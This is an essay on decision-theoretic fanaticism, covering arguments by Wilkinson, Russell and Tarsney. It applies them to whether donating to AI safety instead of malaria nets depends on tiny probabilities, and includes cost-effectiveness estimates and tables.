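The donor with capped utility violates it. She prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^13 lives, with an expected utility of about 9 × 10^-10, to saving one life for certain, with a utility of 10^-12. But if all the payoffs are 10,000 times larger, she switches to the certain option. Saving 10,000 lives for certain has a utility of about 10^-8, while a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives has an expected utility of at most 10^-9.

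Wilkinson thinks this is incoherent, partly because the total view has no privileged unit of value. Outcomes worth 1 and 2 on one scale are worth 10,000 and 20,000 on another, and a change of units shouldn't alter our choices. But the donor can agree with that. Saving 10,000 people is a different outcome from saving one, not the same outcome in different units. She can also agree that every life adds equally to the total and still be more cautious when more lives are at stake.

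An anti-fanatic who wants to keep Scale Independence must refuse the long shot however small the certain good is. Wilkinson shows that there must then be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than any benefit at the higher one, however small. For example, someone with a cutoff at exactly one in a billion prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of curing a headache to a very slightly smaller chance of saving 10^(10^10) lives. Nobody can measure probabilities precisely enough to apply such a rule.

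Fanaticism also involves a sudden jump, between a probability of zero and any probability above it. Wilkinson finds that jump more acceptable because, as he told Smith, the two differ in kind. The dilemma is therefore a strong objection to fixed cutoffs but a weaker one to capped utility.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

The third argument adapts an objection to the view that we should maximise average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their lives affect the average. Most philosophers find this absurd. The total view avoids this problem when outcomes are certain, but Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces it again when outcomes are uncertain.

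The worst version affects theories that violate Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two lotteries doesn't change their ranking. Theories that cap utility usually violate it. The donor above would rather save 10,000 lives for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^17. But if a distant galaxy already contains 10^14 happy lives, her utility is so near its cap that 10,000 more lives add very little, and she prefers the gamble.

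Theories that satisfy Background Independence face a milder version of this problem. Tarsney showed that enough background uncertainty can make a long shot stochastically dominate a guaranteed good. In some cases, then, the long shot alone is no better than the guaranteed good, but the long shot plus uncertainty about Egypt is strictly better than the guaranteed good plus the same uncertainty. The anti-fanatic's choice then depends on how unsure she is about events she cannot affect.

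Wilkinson's proof relies on the same kind of wide, heavy-tailed background uncertainty as Tarsney's. Distant galaxies are a better example of this than ancient Egypt, which is a poor fit for a distribution with no upper or lower limit. Wilkinson grants that we may know too much about ancient Egypt for the problem to arise.

Wilkinson's fourth argument instead uses uncertainty about the Indus Valley civilisation (3300 to 1300 BCE), about which we know even less. Suppose that years of research would reveal exactly how much value it contained. By Background Independence, the anti-fanatic knows that whatever figure she discovers, she will then judge the long shot no better than the certain good. Yet before doing the research, she must judge the long shot strictly better, because it dominates. She therefore has to choose against the judgement she knows she would make if she learned more. Wilkinson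 calls this the Indology objection and considers it the most serious of the four.

### Russell's coins

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines the Indology objection and a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas. They support Minimal Tradeoffs by appealing to separability, the principle that the ranking of two lotteries shouldn't depend on what happens in places that neither affects.

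A 0.999999 chance of creating a vast number of happy lives is obviously better than a 0.000001 chance of creating one. Suppose the second lottery succeeds exactly when the first would fail, and that in a distant galaxy one extra happy life exists exactly when the first would succeed. Counting the galaxy, the second option guarantees one life, and the first gives a 0.999999 chance of vastly many. If the galaxy is irrelevant, the first is still better, and this is the first step of the continuum. The later steps work the same way.

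Russell shows that separability cannot be true in general if stochastic dominance is true and only the number of happy lives matters. His example uses a fair coin tossed until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 lives if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Two other lotteries, X and Y, also depend on a separate bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, the numbers of lives are as follows.

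| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

If the bonus coin lands tails, X and Y swap rows. Each therefore has a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7, always one life fewer than W at the same probability. So W dominates both X and Y. By separability, W here and a second copy of W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the last row is twice the first, so the two combinations create the same number of lives however the coins land.

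Fanaticism allows similar games even for theories that don't maximise expected value. A fanatic can choose prizes that grow so fast that the whole game is better than any prize it could give. This also causes trouble for the Indology objection, which Russell traces to a principle he calls Negative Reflection. It says that if one option is not better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is not better overall.

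Suppose a fanatic can play one of two independent games of this kind, and the second has slightly better prizes. The second dominates, so she must judge it better. But once she learns which prize the second game would give, it is worth only that finite amount, and the unplayed first game is worth more. She knows in advance that every possible result would reverse her judgement. Wilkinson finds this same fault in anti-fanatics, so the Indology objection can't rely on Negative Reflection as a general principle.

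Russell finds that weaker principles are consistent with fanaticism and still support it. One is separability restricted to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, which is enough for Beckstead and Thomas's argument. But the reason for believing separability was that distant events are irrelevant, and that reason applies however many outcomes a lottery has. If separability fails for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, we should be less confident that it holds for finite ones.

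### Wilkinson's repair

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts Russell's result and proposes a different restriction, applying separability only when the background is statistically independent of both options. Russell's example is then no longer a problem, because X and Y depend on the same coins. The restriction also blocks Beckstead and Thomas's version of the argument, since their galaxy contains the extra life exactly when the first lottery succeeds. But what happened in ancient Egypt is independent of a present-day gamble, so the argument from background uncertainty still leads to fanaticism, and to nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory.

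This restriction has a better rationale than Russell's. Suppose learning the answer to a question would leave us comparing the same two lotteries, with some fixed amount added to every payoff, whatever the answer was. Wilkinson proposes that if one lottery is at least as good as the other given every such answer, it is at least as good overall. Research on the Indus Valley fits this description, because each discovery only changes the fixed amount. Learning the result of one of the fanatic's two games doesn't fit it, because that turns a lottery into a known prize. The principle therefore preserves much of the Indology objection and doesn't count against fanatics.

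However, the argument doesn't refute permissivists who leave some options unranked. It applies only if, given each answer, one option is at least as good as the other. On their view, neither the certain good nor the long shot is better, and the two aren't equally good either, so the condition is never met. A permissivist can leave the two unranked after every possible discovery and still prefer the long shot beforehand, when it dominates.

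Russell describes an everyday case with the same structure as this strange-looking combination. Suppose that neither a wilderness hike nor a one-person show is better than the other, even if one comes with a free sticker. One option gives you the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads and the show if it lands tails. The other gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first option is better overall, since it offers the same chances of the hike and the show, plus a chance of a sticker. Yet once you know how the coin landed, you are comparing a hike, with or without a sticker, to a show, and neither is better.

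### The price of each position

Russell also describes a version of capped utility that fully satisfies separability. It has one cap for value nearby and another for value far away, and adds the two utilities. The drawback is that once the distant value reaches its cap, no number of extra happy lives there could compensate for a large loss here, which amounts to giving up the total view.

Capping utility only for good outcomes still leaves fanaticism about losses. In another of Russell's models, which satisfies Background Independence, a total of n happy lives has a utility of −2^(-n), which never rises above zero. Extending the formula to unhappy lives, which count as negative numbers, gives ten of them a utility of −1,024 and forty a utility of about −1.1 trillion. The model therefore ranks ten unhappy lives for certain above a one-in-a-billion risk of forty.

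| Position | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Expected value with the total view | Separability and reflection as general principles |
| One cap on the world's total utility | Minimal Tradeoffs, Scale Independence and Background Independence |
| Separate caps for near and far | Minimal Tradeoffs, Scale Independence and the total view |
| Ignoring chances below a fixed cutoff | Minimal Tradeoffs, stability under tiny changes in probability, and the value of free but remote chances |
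| Tarsney's dominance rule | A ranking of every pair of options, and separability as a general principle |

Wilkinson's continuum argument still shows what anti-fanatics must deny, and the dilemma still works mainly against cutoffs. The Egyptology argument, once repaired, is the strongest of the four because it assumes only stochastic dominance and the irrelevance of independent background events. The Indology objection still works against someone who insists that the certain good is at least as good as the long shot, but not against someone who leaves the two unranked.

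Fanatics can therefore fairly ask anti-fanatics why distant galaxies should affect a gift to a malaria charity. But fanaticism has similar oddities, because a fanatic who chooses between two of Russell's games also knows she will regret her choice whatever she learns. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks it premature to be confident of any alternative.

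## Malaria nets or AI safety: does the case rest on tiny probabilities?

The arguments about fanaticism matter to a donor only if her choice involves a tiny probability. Critics of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing disasters, often say that the case for it rests on a tiny probability and call it a Pascal's mugging. Defenders often reply that the probability of disaster is far from tiny. The two sides are usually talking about different probabilities.

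### Three probabilities

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and all AI safety work combined has a 1% chance of preventing one. If a single donor supplies a hundred-millionth of that effort, her chance of preventing a catastrophe is about 1 in 10 billion. These three probabilities are consistent with one another, but only the donor's is small enough to resemble those in Pascal's mugging.

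Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains why the chance that your action changes the outcome matters. In the paper's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. He says this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that giving him your wallet changes the result is still tiny.

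Thornley nonetheless thinks AI safety passes the test. He argues that most people are at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will make the key decisions, so their chances are far better than "1 in a bajillion". But this leaves open whether the chance is one in a million or one in a quadrillion.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

A safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026). *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people in AI safety gave the writer estimates such as 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99% for extinction within a decade. The writer's own estimate is about 1%, partly because people who find the danger convincing are the ones who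 take jobs in the field. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio considers even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong unacceptable, according to his interview in 80000_Hours (2026), *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*.

Sceptics reject the premise. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger a story the AI industry has imposed. The writer Cory Doctorow, who titled an April 2026 post *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, doesn't believe AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. FeedBagel's *Cory Doctorow's Critique of AI Doomerism* quotes him calling the worry "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy".

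Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, asks whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk think it is negligible, or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable. Ball and Doctorow hold something like the view that the risk is negligible, which is a claim about the facts and doesn't depend on a view about fanaticism. If they are right, money for AI safety should go elsewhere for ordinary reasons. But a 1% or 10% chance is not Pascalian, and people plan around such chances all the time.

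### From a billion dollars to one donor

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety spending achieves, so they choose figures they consider very cautious. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, well below the 5% median in a survey they cite of 352 AI researchers. They assume that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, which would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000.

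Each $100 therefore cuts the risk by 10^-12. In expectation, that saves a trillion lives on their main estimate of 10^24 future lives, and 100 lives on their most restrictive estimate of 10^14. The same $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives, at $4,000 per life. Their AI scenarios also include permanent rule by an AI or a dictator over a large population. The case for preventing these outcomes doesn't depend on the view that creating extra happy people is good, because many people would exist either way.

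Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, but they reply that a probability of 1 in 100,000 isn't especially small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* also treats one-in-a-million risks as large enough to act on, noting that people routinely insure against them.

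The reply is weaker for a single donor. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that, if effects are proportional, a $10,000 gift cuts the risk by 1 in 10 billion. (They cite a $10 billion programme here, but the result matches their earlier figure of $1 billion.) The nearest everyday case they find is wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason. They tentatively conclude that our intuitions about society's choice are right and those about very small chances are unreliable.

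Ignoring chances below a fixed cutoff of, say, one in a billion has an awkward result. A government should weigh a $1 billion programme seriously, but 100,000 people who could fund the same programme with $10,000 each may all treat their gifts as worthless, because each gift's chance of making a difference can fall below the cutoff.

### Is voting a Pascal's mugging?

A reader of Thornley's post asked whether voting is a Pascal's mugging too. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better government is worth $100 to each of 100 million citizens. The vote's expected value is then $100. In a larger country, the chance would be smaller but more people would benefit, so the expected value would stay modest.

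A gift to AI safety is like voting if we count only people alive now, because the large stakes offset the small probability. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $10,000 buys a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 8 billion people, or 0.8 expected lives. If we count 10^52 future lives instead, the expected number of lives saved is 10^42. The comparison with voting then fails, because the stakes overwhelm the small probability.

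Voting differs from donating to AI safety in other ways too. Votes matter even when they don't decide the winner, because parties respond to vote totals. Elections are also frequent enough for people to estimate how often one is close, while there is no such record of AI catastrophes. And voting takes an hour, whereas $10,000 could buy malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill, who use voting to argue that tiny benefits to each person can add up to a duty, concede that their examples don't involve giving up a chance to save many identified people.

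### One billion dollars

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to spend and malaria nets save one life per $2,000, a round figure chosen to favor nets. Nets would then save 500,000 people. To save as many lives in expectation, the same money must cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by the amounts below.

| Lives that count | Cut in risk that matches the nets |
|---|---|
| The 8 billion people now alive | about 6 × 10^-5 (6 in 100,000) |
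| 10^16 future lives | 5 × 10^-11 |
| 10^52 future lives | 5 × 10^-47 |

The top row doesn't depend on future generations or tiny probabilities. Its target is demanding but ordinary, and counting years of life instead of lives would raise it, since nets mostly save small children. In the second row, the target drops to 1 in 20 billion because so many people might live later. The target in the last row is so low that it hardly tests AI safety, since even Balfour's man in the pub, who offers a 10^-15 chance of saving humanity for the price of a pint, would easily meet it.

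Nobody has measured how much $1 billion would actually cut the risk. Published guesses differ by a factor of more than ten million:

- *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* puts AI safety at $375 per present life saved, against $4,500 for global health. With 8 billion people, that implies a cut of about 3 in 10,000.
- An estimate by Benjamin Todd, which Tarsney cites in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, is that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point. At constant returns, $1 billion would cut it by 1 in 10,000.
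- Tarsney's own figure is a deliberately pessimistic lower bound for work on existential risk in general. He assumes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise the chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A grant of $1 million buys 20,000 of those 10^16 working hours, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14. For $1 billion, that becomes 2 × 10^-11.

| Estimate | Cut per $1 billion | Expected lives, present people only | Expected lives, 10^16 future lives |
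|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritizing x-risks* | 3 × 10^-4 | 2.7 million | 3 × 10^12 |
| Todd | 10^-4 | 800,000 | 10^12 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 10^-5 | 80,000 | 10^11 |
| Tarsney | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.16 | 200,000 |

The nets save 500,000 lives. If only present people count, AI safety saves more than that on the first two estimates and fewer on the others, including Greaves and MacAskill's. The case for AI safety can therefore do without astronomical numbers, but only if the spending is several times more effective than Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound. The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes such a case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He notes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, though he doesn't claim to know that they can.

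Tarsney instead uses a dominance threshold, the certain good divided by the background spread. For a certain good of 500,000 lives and a spread of 10^9 lives, the threshold is about 5 in 10,000. All four estimates fall below that, so someone who accepts his rule may choose the nets even if AI safety has a far higher expected value. With a spread of 10^12 lives, the threshold falls to 5 in 10 million, and every estimate except Tarsney's exceeds it. In a note, Tarsney says our uncertainty is probably large enough to require even anti-fanatics to prioritize reducing existential risk when that has the higher expected value, but he considers such cases borderline.

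This test also avoids the awkward result for small donors, because it gives the lone donor and the foundation the same answer. A gift of $10,000 buys a hundred-thousandth of the cut in risk, but the nets it could have bought would save only five people, so the threshold falls by the same factor.

### The chance of a vast future

The comparison so far depends on an assumed number of future lives. A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argued that when critics mention Pascal, the small probability they mean is the chance that the future will contain septillions of beings. That chance is even smaller if the risk of near-term extinction is high.

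Tarsney built a model that includes this uncertainty. A donor with $1 million can fund public health and produce 10,000 years of healthy life, or fund work on existential risk and raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by p = 2 × 10^-14. His example is pandemic research, but the model applies to other extinction risks. The benefit lasts until some later event cancels it. Humanity might die out anyway, for instance, or another civilisation might have taken its place. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the expected value of the grant is

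p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here t is the time since the end of the thousand years, v(t) is the value civilisation produces per year at time t, and e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the benefit by then.

If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, the integral is roughly 6 billion divided by r, so the grant beats public health only if r is below about 1.2 × 10^-8, or one cancelling event every 80 million years. If humanity instead spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports 300 million people, r only has to be below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years.

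Nobody knows the value of r, or whether humanity will settle other stars. But even a small credence in optimistic assumptions can greatly raise the grant's expected value. Suppose the donor gives space settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if it happens, gives r a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a millionth or less. Her grant then has at least 47 times the expected value of the health programmes. Nearly all of the grant's expected value comes from this one-in-a-million scenario, in which it still has only a 2 × 10^-14 chance of making a difference.

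Tarsney suggests that the advantage could depend on a combined probability of 10^-18 or less. Someone who puts p at 10^-7, and thinks space settlement and long-term stability are more likely than not, might have to ignore chances as large as 10^-8 before preferring public health. Tarsney concludes that longtermism needs either contestable empirical claims or a willingness to act on minuscule probabilities. Anyone who defends AI safety by appeal to the far future faces the same choice, but defending it for the sake of people alive today requires only the empirical claims.

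### Are the estimates too unreliable to multiply?

*Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* compares longtermists to astrologers because longtermists can always answer a counterargument by positing more future people. *A case against strong longtermism* shows that, with 10^24 future lives, spending the entire GDP of the United States to cut existential risk by only 0.0000000000005% would be as cost-effective as giving to the best global health charities.

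Greaves and MacAskill reply that uncertainty about the inputs doesn't make every input reasonable. They suggest that, on their most restrictive estimate of 10^14 future lives, nets could be the better choice if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001% and spending $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. The spending would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They find this combination of inputs unreasonable, but grant that the issue is contentious.

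This is a fair reply when the future is large, because the estimates can be wrong by several orders of magnitude without changing the answer. It doesn't help when only present people count, since the break-even point of 6 in 100,000 lies in the middle of the published guesses. We also need to correct for the optimiser's curse, described in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be one we have overestimated, especially when the estimates are speculative. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) adds that before acting on a small probability of a huge loss, we need to put a lower bound on the probability and look for other hypotheses where probability times loss is equally large.

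### Is the future smaller than it looks?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that the usual figures ignore background risk, the chance that humanity dies out in some other way. With a 20% risk of extinction in every century, the expected number of lives falls from Bostrom's 10^16 to 4 × 10^9. With a 1% risk, it falls to 10^11. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, it saves about 40,000 lives in the first case, fewer than the 500,000 that nets would save, and a million in the second, which is more.

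A high estimate of existential risk can therefore weaken the longtermist case if the risk stays high. Thorstad also objects that populations don't automatically grow to fill the available space. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that no more than 20 to 30 billion people are yet to be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Even with 30 billion future lives, the expected value of AI safety would be only 300,000 lives on the same assumption.

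The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that we should give some credence to a future in which advanced AI nearly eliminates the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a future is possible and a 10% chance that we survive long enough to reach it. Thorstad's point then lowers the value of reducing existential risk by a factor of 100, which is small compared with 10^52. Even a 0.01% chance that the 10^52 figure is right contributes 10^48 expected lives. A reader objected that the argument now depends on a technology that can remove all other risks, and that many people, including funders, will find this version of the argument much less attractive.

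Bentham's Bulldog is right about the expected value, but his reply brings back the tiny probabilities. His three percentages multiply to one in a million. Multiplying that by the 1 in 10 billion chance that a $10,000 gift makes the difference gives 10^-16, the same credence that Pascal gave the mugger. A fanatic can accept a probability that small, but a donor who wants to avoid fanaticism can't use this reply to defend her gift.

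### Could safety work do harm?

Another reader of Thornley's post pointed out that the mugger in the story either helps or does nothing, whereas AI safety work might cause a catastrophe. The reader claimed that most people in the field think some respected projects are making things worse, but that they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should take this into account.

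Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be too pessimistic to think success no more likely than harm. That is plausible for the field as a whole, but the calculation depends on how much more likely success is. If spending $1 billion has a 3 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing one, it reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000 on net, and an error of 1 in 100,000 in either figure could double that reduction or erase it. A larger future doesn't solve this problem, because it multiplies the harm as well as the benefit. With 10^52 lives at stake, a donor who is wrong about the direction of the effect does far more damage than any number of malaria nets could offset.
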